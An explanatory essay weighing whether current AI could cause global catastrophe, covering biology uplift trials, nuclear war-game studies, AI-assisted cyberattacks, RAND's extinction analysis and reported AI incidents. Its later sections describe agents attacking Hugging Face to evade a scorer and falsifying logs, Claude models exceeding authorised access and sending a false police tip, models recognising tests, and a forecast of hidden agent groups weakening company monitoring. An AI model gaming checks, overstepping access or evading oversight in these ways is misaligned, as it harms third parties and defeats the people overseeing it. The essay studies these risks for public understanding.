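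A fair first test is whether misuse of today's AI could reach Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for a global catastrophe (10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage), because an attack that couldn't do this much harm couldn't end humanity either. People worry most about a deliberate pandemic, a nuclear war and an attack on the computers that societies depend on.

### How researchers measure biological uplift

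Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do harm, compared with the other help available. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone, and compare the two groups' success rates. If 10% of the internet-only group and 20% of the AI group succeed, the uplift is twofold.

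The ratio doesn't show how dangerous AI is, because the number of attacks also depends on how many people try and how likely they are to succeed without AI:

Expected successful attacks = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

Even a perfect measurement of how much AI improves an untrained person's chance of making a biological weapon would leave the risk very uncertain. Nobody has good estimates of how many people would try, how likely each would be to succeed without AI, or how many more might try because of AI. For example, using invented numbers, if 20 untrained people try in a decade and each has a one-in-10,000 chance, doubling that chance raises the expected number of successes from 0.002 to 0.004. If each has a one-in-100 chance, doubling it raises the expected number from 0.2 to 0.4.

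Most trials have tested written answers. In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a trial with 50 biologists and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Later models did much better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answer written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds do longer tasks on a computer. People with AI were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts without it. About nine in ten participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

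### From correct answers to laboratory work

Answering questions about viruses is much easier than working with them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that simulated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block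 dangerous biology.

The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks:

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Nearly everyone failed, and AI made no detectable difference. It did seem to help with parts of the work. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more of the AI group reached 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have slightly lowered people's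 chances or more than doubled them, though a modest benefit is most likely. The researchers designed this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than the planned comparison.

Several observations may help explain why the models' high test scores didn't carry over to the trial. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better on the cell task than people who used it less. During the trial, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

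The trial is reassuring about what beginners could do with the AI of mid-2025, but less so than its main result suggests. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it to estimate the worst case, since newer models make fewer mistakes and users are becoming more skilled. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, while a real attacker would have to arrange all of this in secret. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the trial's design.

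Trained biologists could be a greater worry than beginners. They can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which Hong and colleagues suggest may be why AI has helped professional researchers more. Trained people also start with a higher chance of success, so multiplying that chance by the same factor adds more danger. But no comparable public trial has tested whether AI helps experts with this kind of laboratory work, and the written trial with GPT-4 is much too old to answer the question.

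### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies publish thresholds of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain such weapons and use them. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold, though it had not determined that it had. In one of Anthropic's small trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

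The companies made these decisions because their tests could no longer rule out that AI can help amateurs make biological weapons, though the decisions are sometimes taken as admissions that it can. Claude Opus 4, the model Anthropic could not clear, was among those in Hong and colleagues' trial, where the models did not measurably help beginners finish the laboratory work. Anthropic's precaution was still sensible, because it had to decide before anyone knew that result and a mistake could have been very harmful.

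The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 says that AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. It adds that it is still hard to tell how far material obstacles continue to hold attackers back.

History suggests that these obstacles are considerable. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody. But the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme long before modern AI, so AI is not necessary for such an attack. AI could help people who lack knowledge, though it would help much less with their other problems.

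The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is above Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for a global catastrophe. A deliberate pandemic is the clearest way a small group might cause one, but nobody has shown that today's AI would give such a group a good chance of success.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments already have nuclear weapons, so people could start a nuclear war without AI. The worry is that leaders will rely on AI for advice during a crisis and that the advice will be reckless.

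In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened in three. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose it in one, and in the other two the accident rule turned a lesser choice by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into all-out war. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

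Payne's 95% includes every game in which either side reached tactical nuclear use or a higher step. The higher steps include threats of larger strikes, so the share of games with an actual explosion may be lower. The states were fictional, the prompts made at least one leader inclined to take risks, and the game had a winner. In some scenarios, a player also read that its opportunity might not come again. A model that uses nuclear weapons to win a game may advise a real government differently. Payne had no human players to compare with the models, and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

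A much larger study found AI models far less likely to favor using nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios. In the scenarios about escalating a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

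Part of the difference comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made around 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%). The rest of the difference probably comes from the settings, since Jensen and colleagues asked for a single multiple-choice answer, while the models in Payne's games faced an opponent that provoked them turn after turn.

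Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and the answers were the same each time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. That difference may partly reflect the countries' actual policies, so it isn't necessarily bias, and it is less clearly a problem than giving different advice when a question is repeated.

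Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either. Both papers cite an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now old, and the simulation had no nuclear options, so researchers still do not know whether current models would give worse nuclear advice than people.

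### What governments have promised about launch decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements. China and the United States jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. India's foreign secretary affirmed it in February 2026, and in May the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because it considers them undefined.

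Russia's objection may be self-serving, but states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that there is no agreed way to hold governments to their promises, and calls for a formal commitment, ideally a binding one. The major nuclear-armed states opposed a United Nations General Assembly resolution that asked states to publish policies putting human control into practice. ORF, an Indian think tank, attributes their opposition to a wish to avoid commitments that might limit them later.

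Even if governments kept their promise, it would address only part of the danger. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. If he had trusted the computer, a human would still have been "in the loop". AI might make such mistakes more likely by presenting a wrong assessment persuasively, or less likely by comparing more sources than an officer could in a few minutes. The war games don't show which effect is larger.

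A large nuclear war could easily kill more than 10 million people, but AI would at most contribute to one, because it would also take a crisis, weapons and leaders willing to use them. Researchers have shown that models often recommend threats in simulations, but not that AI has brought any government closer to launching nuclear weapons.

### The strike on the school in Minab

For now the Pentagon is mostly adopting AI for other work, such as planning and intelligence analysis, according to War on the Rocks, a website about military strategy. The Pentagon used AI for these purposes in the war against Iran, where one strike led to a dispute that is directly relevant to how useful human control is.

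On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting system, had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, accepted that AI helped with the targeting but believed that a human made the final decision.

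Early critics blamed the military's use of automation. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

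The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and they were still unpublished in late November. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises their account that investigators found flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Its headline therefore goes further than the findings it describes.

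These accounts are compatible, because software can recommend a target based on old information and a person can approve it without checking properly. This kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had relied on outdated maps. But AI may make such mistakes more frequent by speeding up the work, which leaves less time to check whether a building has become a school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or over 40 an hour.

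The strike was a terrible loss of life but nowhere near a global catastrophe. It matters to the nuclear question because the safeguard governments promise, a human who makes the final decision, was apparently in place and didn't prevent it. People would give a nuclear launch far more attention than one target among a thousand, but they might have only minutes to decide and would depend just as heavily on information from their systems.

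### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

The clearest evidence that people are already misusing AI on a large scale comes from cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, some built to test an organisation's defences, with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. The agency believes AI makes attacks faster, cheaper, more numerous and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

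The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including in government and law enforcement. The notice is about software that automates ordinary hacking, not superintelligence in the usual sense. Its title uses the term because American agencies now have to call all AI "super intelligence". In *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, Skinner (2026) adds that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI named no victims or culprits, so outsiders can't judge how much damage the attacks did. Officials blamed technical problems, not hackers, for most of the outages that had disrupted American services in the preceding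 weeks.

The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency thought good security practice, such as installing updates promptly and limiting what each account can do, would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. It is encouraging that defenders already know what to do, but many organisations failed to take these measures even before AI.

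Richard Horne, the agency's head, had made this point three weeks earlier, saying that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale "that was once unimaginable" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI also helps defenders find these weaknesses. Technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. At that time experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The International AI Safety Report had said in February that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, but that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The autumn's attacks are some evidence that attackers have gained more, at least against organisations that are slow to install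 updates.

Even so, the attacks of autumn 2026 fell far short of a global catastrophe. The NotPetya attack of 2017, among the costliest ever, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, a thousandth of Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. Reaching the threshold would probably require attackers to disable power, payments or communications in many countries at once and prevent repairs for weeks. Few people have a reason to try. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want, and most criminals want money, which would be worth little if banks stopped working.

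A government at war might have different aims, and attackers' abilities are still growing. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A December post, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says advances in the most capable models change the risk for all organisations. Similar models soon become widely available. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by only about half a year.

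It is reassuring that attackers are using nothing new, but that could also change. Skinner mentions a warning by Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, that advances in AI might threaten the encryption that protects internet traffic. If someone broke a widely used method of encryption, ordinary good security would not be enough until organisations had replaced that method. The damage might then have been almost impossible without AI, whereas in the attacks seen so far AI has made familiar crimes cheaper and faster.

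## Whether today's AI could destroy humanity on its own

People directed the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, but an older fear is that an AI system might kill everyone without anyone telling it to. The most detailed study of what that would take is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy.

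### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread to be wiped out. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer explains that they asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and that they did not count a collapse that left survivors.

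The first scenario was nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team found extinction by disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and the team thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To leave fewer than 5,000, a pathogen would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. Several pathogens together might come close to that, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction and did not rule it out.

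The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Industry can make greenhouse gases that are far stronger than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called this scenario "a true extinction threat" that might disprove their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute.

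From these scenarios they drew up four things an AI would need:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running without people, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society collapsed.

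An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. The team concluded that extinction by these means is not plausible unless someone or something intends it, and that even then the obstacles are large. But Vermeer thinks developers could one day build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The study covers only three known dangers, and a superintelligence might find others. The study's first requirement also doesn't fit the scenario of Yudkowsky and Soares, in which machines kill people as a side effect of using the world's energy and materials. Both objections are about future systems, so they do little to weaken the study as a test of today's AI.

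A more relevant limit is that RAND considered only extinction, not a permanent AI takeover that people survive. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* also points out that an AI with permanent control could take as long as it liked to kill people, using much simpler means than those RAND studied.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had loosened their usual safeguards to see their full abilities, and some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack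 on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The aim was trivial for an attack of this size. The agents already had a way to produce answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to detect the cheating. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so they could evade detection. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built in the check that the agents expected, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

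The agents' cooperation was more surprising. One coordinated much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

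The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they reached an internal database, login credentials, a small amount of source code and five customers' datasets. Hugging Face said soon afterwards that it had found no sign of changes to its public models.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The incident is therefore better evidence about what AI companies have in their laboratories than about the products most people use.

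The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, although agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after that. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given the models a real connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

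An attack on a supposed simulation may be poor evidence of how a model would treat a real target, so researchers at Anthropic edited a transcript to add stronger signs that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely.

A similar incident occurred during security tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This time the testers had deliberately provided internet access.

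On 9 October Anthropic disclosed milder cases from its evaluations and internal use. Claude had run commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form and obtained data that required payment or permission. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents.

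In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its job was to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police's reply that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

### Today's AI against RAND's list

None of these incidents is evidence that an AI has met RAND's first requirement, an objective of causing extinction. Anthropic found that its models pursued no aim beyond their assigned exercises, and that some of them tried to stop. OpenAI's agents acted to get a passing score. But this requirement is the easiest to meet, since a person could give an agent such a goal in one sentence.

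Today's systems meet only a small part of the second requirement. Agents can get into computers without authorization, but no one has shown that they can take over missile launchers or chemical plants. The heating scenario would need an industry nearly as large as the plastics industry, and an agent could not build one without a great many people cooperating. Robots may eventually change this. RAND has warned in a separate paper that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from becoming the bodies of hostile AI.

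AI has come furthest with the third, persuasion and concealment. It already out-argues elite debaters in text chats. OpenAI's agents also went undetected for days, though more because monitoring was weak than because they hid skilfully. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, but the ones the investigators saw were easy to notice. The agents were targeting the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Secretly producing hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas, by contrast, would probably require fooling workers, inspectors and climate scientists for years.

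Today's AI almost entirely lacks the fourth requirement, because it still needs people to run its power stations and chip factories. RAND's team wrote that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on people even more directly, because they ran on OpenAI's computers. Their activity declined after many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine.

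Since an AI would need all four, today's systems could not carry out any of RAND's scenarios by themselves. A takeover that left people alive would be easier in that people would keep the power stations and chip factories running, either unaware of the takeover or with no choice. AI's dependence on human workers is therefore a strong safeguard against extinction but a weak one against losing control.

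### The developers' risk ratings

Anthropic publishes assessments of how likely its models are to cause a disaster by their own actions. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of acting autonomously in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In November 2026 the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain the model, Mythos 5.2 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

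OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's hacking ability as "critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI has promised to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, written soon after the break-in, reports that some safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached this level, and that the company did not reply when asked. One attack on one AI platform does not establish an ability to break into many critical systems. But OpenAI has a strong reason to interpret the threshold in its own favor, because it would have to stop work on a model that crossed it.

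### When a model suspects a test

Ratings like these depend heavily on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

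A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and some models that suspect a test may behave no differently. But researchers have few runs without such suspicion for comparison. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. If the runs are representative of real use, researchers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them and researchers count only the other 40, they can rule out only rates above about 7%, which is far too high for a system that many people use every day. Even those 40 runs may be misleading, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

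Suspecting a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse. A model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise may attack it because it expects to do no harm, as may have happened in some of Anthropic's incidents. The edited transcript suggests that this does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. When models often suspect they are being tested, both alarming and reassuring results are less informative, though the danger is greater when the results are reassuring.

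Other kinds of oversight therefore matter more. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists monitoring models during use and investigating incidents afterwards, alongside testing before release. OpenAI's monitoring failed in July, but the investigation uncovered a great deal, partly because the agents had written out their reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks apparent escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person.

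### Has loss of control begun?

Platformer wrote that "OpenAI lost control of its models". This fits the definition proposed a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which describes loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Oversight clearly failed in July, and the consequences were unintended. It is harder to say whether they were potentially catastrophic, since the agents took data from an AI company and not, for instance, from a hospital that needed its computers to treat patients.

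Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack seems "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expects that within six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. The group could then recruit more capable models as the company built them, weaken the company's monitoring, and gradually gain control of AI development. By then, governments and armies might also depend on these systems.

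Cotra's "50%" is an impression of how much worse the agents' behavior had become in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. It does not mean that AI had half the abilities it would need to take over. The later steps also require better models than those of 2026, so this is largely a forecast about future models, like the September warnings.

Others consider the incident a failure of containment. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward says the system had not "gone rogue", because it was given a task and cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, replies in the same article that hacking another company was obviously not an acceptable way to do the task. He would call the behaviour rogue without assuming that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. Hobbhahn's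 description fits the later findings best. The agents' aim came from the test, but they pursued it in ways nobody wanted, and OpenAI did not stop them in time.

The two readings lead to different expectations:

| | Loss of control has begun | The incidents were failures of containment |
|---|---|---|
| Later incidents | Larger, longer and better hidden | Rarer and smaller as companies improve isolation and monitoring |
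| What agents pursue | Aims that outlast the task, such as staying in a company's systems | Success at the task they were given |
| When a run ends | Other agents carry on its work | The misbehaviour stops |
| By the end of February 2027 | Agents can probably keep a hidden group running inside an AI company | Agents still cannot do this |

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's agents had been sending one another unauthorised messages during training since May, and Platformer cites a Reuters report that one agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions. That is some sign of aims that outlast a single run. But the figure in Anthropic's sandbox tests fell from 39% to 3.1%, though this is less reassuring because models can suspect they are being tested, and the search of 481 million transcripts found no further serious cases.

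If nobody discovers a hidden group of agents by the end of February, a well-hidden group could still exist. A company could learn more by building an isolated copy of its systems, letting agents try to hide there, and asking a separate team to find them. Cotra's forecast would look wrong if the team found them quickly every time. If the team repeatedly missed them, finding none in the company's real systems would be much less reassuring.

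## Whether the damage would be permanent

If AI helped to start a nuclear war or a pandemic that killed billions of people, this would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom and Ord's definitions only if humanity died out or never recovered. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many people would survive and whether they could rebuild. A permanent tyranny is a separate case because it could begin without a collapse.

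### Famine after a nuclear war

After a nuclear war, hunger might kill far more people than the bombs did. Soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, where rain would not wash it out, and block enough sunlight to cool the Earth for about a decade. Among the studies that Jehn (2026) reviews in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, the best-known estimate of the death toll is from Xia and colleagues (2022). They simulated the effects on climate, crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people would have no food by the end of the second year.

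| War | Warheads | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and its allies against Russia | 4,400 | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Even in the worst case, about a billion of the model's 6.7 billion people would survive. Australia would do better than most countries because its wheat would keep growing.

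These numbers depend on what people do after the war. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, that farmers would not switch to hardier crops, and that people would use up all stored food in the first year. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, assumed the same 150 million tonnes of soot but included people's efforts to adapt. In their model, people ration food, plant cold-tolerant crops, and quickly expand production of seaweed, sugar from plant fibre and protein from microbes that feed on methane. If countries also kept trading, there could be enough food for everyone. With no trade and no adaptation, there would be a global famine, as in the earlier study.

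Feeding everyone would depend on trade, and *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) estimated that many countries would lose between half and all of their food imports. Jehn, who co-wrote both papers, thinks the main obstacles to feeding everyone are cooperation and distribution, not physics, and says that hardly anyone has studied how countries could keep trading after a nuclear war. The estimate of 5.3 billion therefore applies if the world barely responds, and the estimate of enough food for all applies if it responds extremely well.

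A rich country might survive without farming. Adin Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, estimates that the United States could feed its whole population on microbes and synthetic food. It would need about 16% of its natural gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. But it would have to build the factories before its stored food ran out, which would be much harder if the disaster had destroyed its industry.

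Scientists also disagree about how much soot there would be. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university researchers generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally do not. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons influences their conclusions. Jehn notes that Los Alamos's data and code are hard to obtain, but also that critics consider the university researchers' assumptions too pessimistic.

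The National Academies committee that reviewed the evidence for the US Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the matter. It said that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to society's response. The committee thought countries were more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia and colleagues' worst case. The real toll could be far lower than 5.3 billion deaths, and even that many would fall far short of extinction.

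### How few survivors would be too few

Past pandemics have also left many survivors, but those survivors did not always recover their institutions. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, and the Black Death killed up to half of Europe's. After Europeans arrived in the Americas, epidemics killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. Descendants of the survivors still live there, but the Aztec and Inca states never returned, because conquerors took over while the population was collapsing.

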